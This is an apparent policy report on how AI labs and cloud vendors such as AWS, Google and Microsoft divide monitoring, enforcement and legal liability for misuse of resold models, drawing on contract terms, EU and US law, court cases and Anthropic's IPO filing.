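In 2025 Anthropic dropped the passage about usage data from its Bedrock terms, but a copy of its service-specific terms saved in June 2026 still ruled out Anthropic's access to what customers stored on Bedrock or Google's cloud. By then Anthropic had added a programme through which customers could volunteer their data. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each lab's models in a separate account that the lab cannot enter. AWS's May 2026 service terms allowed it to share information about a customer's use of a model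 with the lab, but not the customer's content.

The same terms prevent labs from accessing a model that a customer has fine-tuned on Bedrock. This protects the customer's data and investment. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and the lab, which knows most about them, cannot test whether they still work. AWS could test them, but it promises to access the customised model only where necessary to run the service or obey the law.

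In June 2026, AWS added a clause requiring customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to Anthropic receiving their content for abuse detection (ConductAtlas, 2026). AWS had deleted the clause by 1 September. A smaller change that June allows AWS to tell Anthropic when a request carries metadata labels from products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (ConductAtlas, 2026). The stated purpose is to work out which products people use, so this change would do little to help Anthropic find misuse.

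ConductAtlas (2026) noted that the terms for Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS added on 11 May 2026, are different. Under these terms, customers authorise AWS to pass their content to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS in a location it chooses.

### Exemptions from monitoring

Vendors sometimes agree to monitor a customer less. Google normally starts with safety classifiers. If these detect suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts and have people review them, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. As of September 2025, Google kept the logged prompts for up to 30 days in the customer's chosen region, and customers could ask to opt out of the logging. Microsoft has a similar scheme for approved customers.

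An exempt customer still has to obey the usage policy, but the vendor gives up some of its ability to check whether it does. This may be reasonable for a hospital that has its own compliance staff and whose prompts contain patients' records. But a company that planned to misuse a model would also want the exemption, so the risk depends largely on how carefully the vendor checks applicants.

A vendor that exempts a customer from monitoring may also be giving up evidence about another company's model. When Microsoft exempts a customer that uses OpenAI's models, OpenAI can't monitor that customer itself, because it doesn't receive the prompts. OpenAI may have agreed to such exemptions in its contract with Microsoft, but customers can't see those terms.

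A lab can rule out exemptions from monitoring by making monitoring a condition of reselling its model. Some labs require AWS to impose human review on its customers, an obligation known as a pass-through term. AWS would gain little from adding this rule itself, since human review makes the model harder to sell to banks, hospitals and insurers.

Unlike exemptions from monitoring, Anthropic's verification programmes only change what its safeguards block. A security firm in such a programme can do more with the model, but approval does not in itself stop anyone from reviewing what the firm does. This kind of exemption seems safer for dangerous work, because the company that grants it can still withdraw it after seeing how the customer behaves.

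### What customers must require of their users

Anthropic's Usage Policy also covers end users, but a contract ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it. A policyholder who types a question into the insurer's chatbot has probably not accepted Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic has to enforce the policy on end users through the insurer.

The 2024 terms for Bedrock required customers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users followed the policy. The current terms permit use only if the customer and its users comply. Under the old wording, an insurer that had trained its staff and set sensible controls could argue that it had complied with the contract even if one handler broke the policy, but that argument is weaker now. Under either version, Anthropic could seek a suspension over one user's violation.

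Customers must also warn users that Claude's factual statements may be wrong and need checking. If they offer a chatbot to the public, they must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product itself. A business that gives its staff Claude through a Team or Enterprise plan must tell them that Anthropic's Usage Policy applies.

AWS more directly requires a customer to suspend an end user's access immediately on learning that the user has broken AWS's rules. This is much less drastic than suspending the customer, since the insurer could lock out the handler who wrote the phishing emails while everyone else kept working on their claims. Cohere requires the customer to report a user's violation immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting the user off. But the customer has a reason not to report violations, because Cohere treats a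 user's breach as the customer's own and can make the customer pay for claims that result from it.

These duties begin when the customer knows about a violation. The general terms of Anthropic, AWS and Cohere do not require a business to monitor its users, so an insurer that doesn't monitor its users will rarely have anything to report. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services asked for more. As of 2025, it required customers to test their applications, give people a way to report problems, and put measures in place to detect fraudulent users. Such duties are useful because the customer knows its users by name, but Microsoft would still have to find out whether the customer had carried them out.

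The contracts also restrict who can get access. Anthropic forbids customers to resell Claude without its approval, though they may build it into their own products, and AWS forbids customers to resell its services. These restrictions are partly commercial, but they also keep out unknown middlemen. Someone who bought many accounts and resold the access would hide the real users from both companies.

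Anthropic allows customers and their end users to use its models only in the countries and regions it supports. In September 2025 it also barred companies more than half owned by businesses from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the barred companies operated. Cohere has its own list of restricted locations. A vendor can check a customer's billing address fairly easily, but checking ownership takes more work, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore may have a local address and bank account. Checking where end users are is harder still. If the insurer let policyholders use its chatbot from abroad, AWS and Anthropic would see requests coming from the insurer's servers, and only the insurer would know where the policyholders were.

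The table sets the main terms side by side. The row for Google uses Anthropic's 2024 terms.

| How the customer gets the model | Usage policies | Who may suspend access | What the lab receives | What the customer must do about its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude directly from Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic, with reasonable efforts to give written notice | Prompts and outputs | Keep them within Anthropic's rules and regions, and warn them about errors |
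| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's and AWS's | AWS, immediately on notice; Anthropic, on the same terms as for direct customers | Usage information without content, except for some models between June and September 2026 | The same, and suspend anyone it knows has broken AWS's rules |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic's and AWS's | Either company, as on Bedrock | Prompts, outputs and metadata | The same as on Bedrock |
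| Claude on Google's cloud | Anthropic's and Google's | Google, immediately on notice; Anthropic, by requiring Google to act | Usage data without content | Make reasonable efforts to keep them within Anthropic's policy, and warn them about errors |
| Cohere's models on Bedrock | Cohere's and AWS's | AWS, immediately on notice; Cohere can tell the customer to cut off a user | Usage data such as volume | Report violations to Cohere and follow its instructions |

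### Software companies further down the chain

Many businesses never see any of these contracts, because they buy software from a company that gets its models from AWS. The software company is AWS's customer, and it has to pass the lab's rules on to its own customers, which it often does by linking to them.

Hyland makes document management software. Its additional AI terms, *Third Party* (2026), consist of one sentence that refers customers to AWS's service terms and to AWS's page on other companies' models. To find out whether it could let Hyland's software reject insurance claims, a business would have to open that page, find the section for the right lab, read Anthropic's commercial terms, and follow a link from them to the Usage Policy, which requires a qualified person to review the decision. A diligent lawyer would find this requirement, but a claims manager might not.

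ClickHouse, a database company, lists the models it uses, all of which AWS hosts on Bedrock, and links to each lab's terms. Its *Applicable model developer terms* says the links are for the customer's convenience and makes the customer responsible for compliance. The rules are easier to find than in Hyland's document, but the customer still has to work out how they apply to its own use.

IPsoft, which sells automation software, links to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere and adds restrictions of its own. Customers may not use the AI features to infringe other people's rights or to train other models, and may not claim that IPsoft has vetted an output. These restrictions mainly concern intellectual property and IPsoft's own reputation. Customers would have to read the labs' policies to find rules on weapons, surveillance or insurance decisions.

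Vendors can also mislabel links to the labs' rules. The software company DataRobot gives customers a large table of documents for each model provider. DataRobot's *AI Policy* puts the link to Anthropic's Usage Policy under the heading "Provider's Copyright Policy". A customer looking for copyright rules would instead find rules on malware and human review, which customers who need them might miss.

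Linking has one clear advantage over copying, which is that a link leads to the current version of the rules. Labs and vendors change their terms often. AWS issued at least seven versions of its service terms between early May and the start of September 2026, though not every change concerned AI. If a software company had copied out Anthropic's rules in October, its copy would have been out of date by mid-November. But a customer who is given only a link may never notice that the rules have changed. Adding a short, plain summary of the conditions that matter for the product would avoid most of these problems and take the software company very little work.

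The length of the chain also affects what a lab can do about a violation. AWS and Anthropic have contracts with ClickHouse, which holds the Bedrock account. If one of ClickHouse's customers misuses Claude, they can press ClickHouse to remove that customer, and under AWS's agreement ClickHouse must do so once it knows of the violation. If ClickHouse refuses or cannot identify the customer, the remaining sanction is to suspend ClickHouse, which would also cut off every other business that relies on its AI features.

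## How contracts and the law divide liability

Suspending a customer can prevent further harm, but it doesn't compensate the people that customer has already harmed. If they sue and win, contracts largely determine how the customer, the vendor and the lab share the cost. The law determines whom the injured people can sue, and contracts they never signed usually can't take that right away.

### What labs and vendors promise to cover

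Labs and vendors mainly promise to cover claims over copyright and other intellectual property. Anthropic began offering business customers such an indemnity near the end of 2023, after Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google had made similar promises, according to Mondaq.

Under its standard terms, Anthropic will defend a customer against a claim that Claude's outputs, or the data used to train it, infringed someone's intellectual property, and will pay if the customer loses. This covers only paid use that follows the rules, and it does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's own inputs, its changes to the output, or its combination of Claude with other companies' technology. If a claims handler pasted a newspaper article into Claude and asked for a version for the insurer's website, the insurer would probably have to defend itself against the newspaper's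 claim without Anthropic's help.

Anthropic makes no such promise about other kinds of harm, such as bad advice, discrimination or defamation. It provides outputs "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding when a person should check them. In return, customers make a broader promise to defend Anthropic against any third-party claim related to their inputs, or to use that breaks the Usage Policy, and to pay if Anthropic loses. The terms for Claude on Bedrock, which AWS publishes, contain the same promises from both sides.

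Customers can lose some indemnities by switching off a safeguard. When Microsoft introduced its copyright promise in 2023, the promise covered only customers that used the guardrails and content filters in its products. Google and OpenAI have also excluded customers that disable or ignore filters. If a software company turns off a filter that blocks copies of published code, and the assistant then reproduces a competitor's code, the company may have no indemnity. Anthropic's terms do not mention disabled safeguards, so to refuse indemnity in such a case, Anthropic would have to argue that the customer had modified the service or broken the contract.

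Such a condition gives customers a financial reason to leave the filter on, even if nobody is checking. But it works only for intellectual property. Customers have no cover for harms from malware or dangerous advice, so they lose none by turning off the filters for those.

Labs and vendors also cap what a customer can recover. Anthropic limits its liability, including for negligence, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A start-up that pays £50 a month could recover at most £600, however much harm an output caused. The cap also limits the customer's liability, but it does not apply to either side's indemnity.

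### Trying to recover a large loss

Suppose the insurer's claims assistant misreads a clause about storm damage and recommends rejecting several hundred valid claims. Handlers check the recommendations but miss the error. The policyholders sue, and a court orders the insurer to pay £5 million in compensation on top of the claims it should have paid. The insurer uses Claude on Bedrock under standard terms. Over the past year it has paid £200,000 for Claude and £50,000 for other Bedrock features.

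The insurer would probably turn to Anthropic first, since Anthropic made and sold the model. The indemnity does not cover the policyholders' claims, because they have nothing to do with intellectual property. The insurer cannot rely on a warranty either, because Anthropic expressly does not promise that outputs are accurate. The insurer could still argue that Anthropic was negligent, perhaps because Anthropic knew the model misread such clauses and failed to warn customers. If that argument succeeded, the cap would limit the payment to £200,000. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, and might argue that compensation the insurer paid to policyholders is an indirect loss. If Anthropic won that argument, the insurer would get nothing.

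A claim against AWS is even harder, because AWS neither made nor sold the model. The insurer would have to show that AWS's own service had failed, for example because a Bedrock filter did not work. AWS's standard customer agreement has a similar cap, based on 12 months' payments for the service at fault, which here would be £50,000. Even if both claims succeeded in full, the insurer would recover £250,000, or 5% of what it had to pay.

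If nobody had reviewed the rejections, the insurer would have broken Anthropic's Usage Policy, so if the policyholders also sued Anthropic, the insurer would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment against it, with no cap.

The table compares these outcomes with two copyright claims of the same size.

| Cause of the £5 million loss | Most the insurer could recover | Least it would bear itself |
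|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections that handlers reviewed | £200,000 from Anthropic and £50,000 from AWS | £4.75 million |
| Wrong rejections that nobody reviewed | The same, but with a weaker case | £4.75 million, plus the cost of any claim against Anthropic |
| Claude reproduced someone's text in normal use | £5 million from Anthropic | Nothing |
| A handler pasted in the copied text | Probably nothing | £5 million |

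A large insurer might negotiate a higher cap, and it may have its own insurance against such losses. A court might also refuse to enforce a cap it considered unfair, since Anthropic's cap applies only as far as the law allows. But under the standard terms, the customer bears almost all the cost of a harmful output.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives different duties to different companies in the supply chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts these companies into four roles: the lab that makes a general-purpose model, the fine-tuner that trains it further, the integrator that builds it into a product, and the deployer that uses the product in its work. One company can have several of these roles.

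Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires labs to document how they trained and tested their models, give integrators the information they need to understand a model's abilities and limits, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Labs whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine labs for breaking them.

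Integrators have the heaviest duties for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. They must manage the risks, write instructions, and design the product so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, train staff, keep the product's logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it poses a risk. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's claims assistant, because the high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not decisions on storm damage claims.

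Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes one substantially, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. For example, a retailer that sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Unless the assistant's maker had clearly ruled out such uses, it must then give the retailer the information it needs. That exception gives software vendors a reason to ban high-risk uses in their terms, whether or not they do anything to detect them.

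It is harder to say when fine-tuning makes a company responsible for a new model. Teichmann calls for guidance on this, perhaps based on how much the model's behaviour has changed. In July 2025 the Commission suggested basing it on whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Very few companies will reach that level, because fine-tuning usually needs far less. The test will therefore miss some of the changes that matter most for safety, such as light fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards.

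A vendor like AWS does not fit easily into any of Teichmann's roles when it serves Claude unchanged. AWS runs the model and can see the insurer's prompts, but it has not trained the model, fine-tuned it or built it into a product with a particular purpose, and the insurer is the one using it. The Act assigns responsibility for designing and using AI in some detail, but gives much less detail on companies that operate someone else's model as a service.

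The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. In June 2026 Teichmann still described this change as a proposal.

### Compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive

The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, and fines do not compensate the people harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more to help them get compensation. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes clear that software is a product, including AI used over the internet.

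An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. They can sue both the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component. Suppose a company builds a home heating assistant on Claude, and a fault in Claude causes the assistant to shut off the heating in freezing weather, and the pipes burst. The homeowner could sue the assistant's maker and, if Claude counted as a defective component, Anthropic too. Anthropic would have a defence if the fault came from how the other company had designed the assistant.

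A vendor that sells a product under its own brand can also count as its maker, and so can a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and contracts cannot limit that right. Anthropic's liability cap would therefore still limit claims by the company that bought Claude, but not claims by the homeowner.

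A homeowner could find it very difficult to prove that an AI model was defective, but a court can order the companies to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A court can also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, so the AI Act may help some people win compensation.

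The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. Someone whom AI software unfairly rejected for a job would have to rely on national law instead, as would most of the insurer's policyholders. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI provider was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

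### When a vendor acts for the employer

In the United States, the main test case for vendor liability is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to sort and screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI tools were more likely to reject applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday was not offering the jobs itself, so Mobley argued that it was liable as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, filed a brief in support.

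In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory but allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's software reject applicants, which is normally an employer's job. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications.

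In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to bring their age discrimination claims together, though they had applied for different jobs at different companies. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that this certification was only preliminary. The ruling let Mobley notify other applicants about the case. Their claims rest on disparate impact, a theory that covers practices that put one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the applicants may get less help from the government than Mobley did at first, because President Trump ordered the EEOC in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement.

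Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In June Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside California, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its headquarters in the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin also let the applicants argue that the software used gaps in employment history as a sign of disability, but struck out allegations about Workday's hiring of its own staff, according to the law firm Duane Morris. In July Lin refused to let Workday take the age claims straight to an appeals court, Law360 reported.

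No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone, but the rulings suggest that a software vendor can't avoid a discrimination claim just because its customer makes the job offer. The agent theory would be harder to use against a lab or a cloud vendor. If Workday's software ran on a lab's model, the employers would have delegated the screening to Workday, and the lab would only have supplied a tool. Under this theory, the company most exposed to liability is therefore the one that turns a model into a product for a particular task.

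### When a lab supplies a component

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the liability of a company further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. She sued the app's maker and its founders, who had earlier developed chatbots at Google. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the app's technology.

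In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also found it plausible that Google was liable as a component maker. Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, and under Florida law a supplier can be liable for that if the integration makes the final product defective.

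In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle the case, including the claims against Google. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether Google was responsible. The ruling still helps future claimants because it shows that at least one judge would let a component claim against an AI supplier go ahead. But Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. A lab that sells standard access to its model through Bedrock, and never hears from the company building on it, could argue that it did not take part in the product's design.

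### Newer state laws

California has since made some of these arguments easier for claimants. Its employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, count a company as an employer's agent if it uses an automated system for a task employers traditionally do, such as screening applicants. A state law in force since January 2026 also bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. The law applies equally to labs, vendors and customers, so it does not settle which of them should pay.

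Another California law lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break rules on matters such as preventing suicide. The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which may not be the lab that made the model. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models applies to labs, and requires large ones to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, so the law gives injured people no new right to compensation. Colorado passed a law in 2024 with separate duties for companies that develop high-risk AI and companies that use it, but postponed its effective date.

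### The US government as a customer

The US government can set its own terms when it buys AI. In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, finished a contract clause on how contractors must protect government data in large language models, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause makes the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the government, responsible for carrying it out, even where other companies supply the model.

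The GSA revised several times how far that responsibility should go. Its March 2026 draft made a contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed any part of the AI system. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain that the June draft instead gave separate duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. They warn that contractors might still be responsible for suppliers that have no contract with the government and do not know they are supporting a federal project.

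The GSA dropped the four categories from the final clause. Suppliers now have duties only if they handle government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that Nvidia had asked for roughly this over the summer, arguing that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It must tell the government within 72 hours of a material violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

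A clause that counts companies as subcontractors because they handle the government's data may not cover the lab. Suppose a contractor builds a document assistant for a federal agency with Claude on Bedrock. AWS counts as a subcontractor because it handles the agency's prompts, but Anthropic may not, since it does not normally see them. Yet the contractor must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken the model's safeguards or make its answers less truthful. Anthropic would often be the first to know about such a change, so the contractor might need a separate agreement to make sure it heard in time. If the contractor used Claude Platform on AWS instead, Anthropic would process the prompts and the clause would probably apply to it directly.

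The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a vendor can't use its standard contract to escape these duties. If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failings, it can charge the contractor for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. It can also suspend use of a model at any time. Few private customers could demand such terms. The insurer, for example, has to accept a cap on what Anthropic owes it.

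### Whether labs or deployers should pay

The case for holding labs liable starts from their control over how they build their models. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) argued that courts should ask whether the people who design, test and maintain AI took reasonable care. A lab could not escape liability by pleading that its model is unpredictable, since releasing such a model without proper controls may itself be careless. Nor could it always blame a malicious user, because courts have sometimes treated malicious attacks as foreseeable. For example, a lab that knew a simple trick made its model write malware would struggle to argue that it could not have expected someone to use the trick.

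One reply is that a lab cannot foresee everything that others do with its model. Choi accepts that a lab has a stronger defence if another company has substantially changed the model's behaviour by retraining it. Reasonable care is also hard to define while experts disagree about good practice. Choi suggests that courts could borrow the standard they use for doctors, who are not normally negligent if they follow an established practice in their profession. This standard would count against labs that skip tests everyone else runs, but it would not help much if the whole industry tested too little.

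Negligence law also leaves many victims without a remedy, whichever company they sue. Choi notes that US courts often reject claims for purely financial loss and leave such losses to contracts. The insurer's policyholders have a contract with the insurer but not with Anthropic or AWS, so they could find it difficult to sue either of those two companies over a wrongly rejected insurance claim.

The case for making deployers pay is that they control how they use AI. Teichmann argues that duties should fall on whoever has control and can foresee harm, which makes human review the deployer's job. If the law instead made Anthropic pay for rejections that an insurer never reviewed, Anthropic might refuse to serve insurers.

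Making deployers pay works well for harms they could prevent, but much less well for hidden faults in the model. In theory, a deployer that had to pay for such a fault could recover the money from the lab, which would then have a reason to fix it. But under standard terms, the insurer in the earlier example recovers at most 5% of its loss, so its claim would give Anthropic or AWS very little reason to fix the fault. Customers could press for better terms or switch to another lab, but a small business has little bargaining power and may not learn about the fault until after the harm.

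It makes sense to hold deployers responsible for how they use AI, while letting people sue the lab directly when the fault is in the model. The Product Liability Directive allows such suits for injuries and damage to private property. Errors in office work probably cause financial loss more often, and people who lose money still depend mostly on the deployer for compensation. A vendor that only resells the model should pay for failures in its own work, such as a filter it advertised but never switched on.

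### How much remains undecided

Legal texts show who could be liable, but not how often anyone will pay. The judges in *Mobley* and *Garcia* ruled before trial, when they had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. European courts have not yet had the chance to decide when a general-purpose model counts as a defective component. Nobody can yet say with confidence how a judge would split a loss between a lab, a vendor and a customer that all made mistakes.

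Harm could be common despite the lack of cases. Experts cited in Claims Journal think there has been little litigation over hiring software partly because many applicants do not know employers use it. The insurer's policyholders may not know either. Others may know but decide that a lawsuit over a complicated technology would cost more than they could win.

Another reason disputes between companies may stay hidden is that Anthropic's standard terms send most of them to private arbitration, which for a British insurer would take place in Dublin. If the insurer did try to recover its £5 million, other customers might never find out whether the arbitrator upheld the cap.

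## What company filings and buyers' choices show about incentives

Contracts let labs and vendors cut off a customer but rarely require them to, so whether they do depends partly on what they would lose. The best public evidence of what they would lose is Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed the first public version on 26 October 2026 and the third amendment on 17 November, and priced its shares at $83 a day later (Anthropic, 2026). Investors can sue over false statements in the filing, so its figures are probably reliable. They show Anthropic's incentives, but not how it responds when it finds a customer breaking the rules.

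### Sales through the clouds

Anthropic made 11% of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 the share was about 44%. The marketplaces bill customers and pass the money to Anthropic after taking a fee.

The marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue seems to have fallen over the summer. It was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion in that half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. A nine-month share of 44% therefore implies that marketplaces supplied only about 40% of third-quarter revenue. Some customers may have switched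 to buying directly, or direct sales may have grown faster.

These figures do not reveal how much use of Claude the vendors monitor. In Foundry, for example, Anthropic does that itself.

Reuters obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's IPO filing in September. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report, put Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion in 2025. Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales. It counts the full dollar as revenue and the fees as a marketing cost because it considers itself the principal in the sale, meaning the party that sets the price and provides the service. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

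This accounting dispute has some bearing on enforcement. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic tells investors that it is the one providing the service. Accounting rules don't determine who is legally responsible for misuse, but Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that what happens on Bedrock is only AWS's responsibility.

### Computing debts and shareholdings

Anthropic buys computing power from the same companies that sell its models. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If it falls short with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

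Amazon and Google also own large parts of Anthropic. The filing projected that after the share sale Amazon would hold 14.7% of the stock and Google 13.7%, though the final figures will differ slightly because Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price. The two vendors' shares generally carry no votes, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, so neither vendor can change Anthropic's rules by voting.

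Anthropic's directors have legal room to turn away a profitable customer. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

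The vendors' own filings give only partial information. Amazon reported that it had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it also raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 financial or supply relationships. Each side named the other in only four. Amazon's relationship was one of the four, but Google's was not, despite its large shareholding and cloud contract.

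Less is public about OpenAI, but Microsoft has disclosed some of its dealings with the lab. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's contracted future revenue from business customers. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of AWS's contracted future revenue in September 2026. Cloud companies can depend heavily on one lab even though they sell thousands of products.

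### The risks Anthropic describes to investors

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing spent about 94 of its roughly 300 pages on risks. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long discussion doesn't mean a risk is likely. But the list shows that Anthropic could lose money by being either too lax or too strict.

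Anthropic warns that lax enforcement could let people use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. It adds that insurers might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lab therefore cannot count on insurance to pay for its worst failures, which gives it a reason to prevent them. But once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the lab, a larger one would cost its shareholders nothing more.

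Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The filing warns that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection. It also discusses customers' concerns about Anthropic keeping their data when they use Fable.

Anthropic also describes its dependence on cloud companies as a risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". They can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much computing power they give it and how hard they promote Claude. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it. If Anthropic wanted AWS to suspend one of AWS's most valuable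 customers, it would be asking a company that could hurt it in several ways.

### What a suspension would cost

Suspending a customer would usually cost a lab very little of its revenue, even though it has fewer products than a vendor. About 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the year to September 2026, but in the third quarter Anthropic earned that much roughly every 80 minutes. The very largest customers are exceptions. In 2025 two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, which *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts at $4.6 billion. Suspending either one would have cost Anthropic about $550 million a year.

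How much a vendor loses by cutting off a customer depends mostly on what the customer does next. Suppose a customer pays $10 million a year for Claude through Bedrock and $30 million for other AWS services, and AWS keeps 16% of the Claude payments. AWS then cuts off the customer's access to Claude. The table shows how much each company's yearly income from the customer would change, ignoring the cost of running the models and what AWS earns by renting computers to Anthropic.

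| What the customer does next | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Stops using AI models | −$8.4 million | −$1.6 million |
| Switches to an OpenAI model on Bedrock | −$8.4 million | Little change, if the fee is similar |
| Buys Claude directly from Anthropic | +$1.6 million | −$1.6 million |
| Moves everything to Google's cloud and uses Claude there | No change, if the fee is similar | −$31.6 million |
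| Moves everything to Google's cloud and uses Gemini | −$8.4 million | −$31.6 million |

AWS loses very little by withdrawing one model if it can sell the customer another, but it could lose a lot by angering the customer. It therefore has a reason to be stricter about access to a model than about the whole account. But a customer that misused Claude may misuse an OpenAI model in the same way.

Anthropic's losses from suspending a customer also depend on how much spare computing power it has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's minimum payments to cloud providers stay the same if customers leave, so in a slump each suspension would leave it paying for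 computers it could not use. In the third quarter of 2026, however, it was short of computing power and spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity. Suspending a customer then would have freed capacity for someone else, so enforcement probably cost Anthropic less than it would in a slump.

### Whether diversified vendors are stricter or indifferent

One view is that vendors enforce rules more strictly than labs because they depend less on the revenue from any one model. AWS would survive losing every Claude customer, and a scandal on Bedrock could damage the reputation of its other services. The opposite view is that vendors don't care much about enforcement, because they receive a small part of the payment and a scandal may hurt the lab more.

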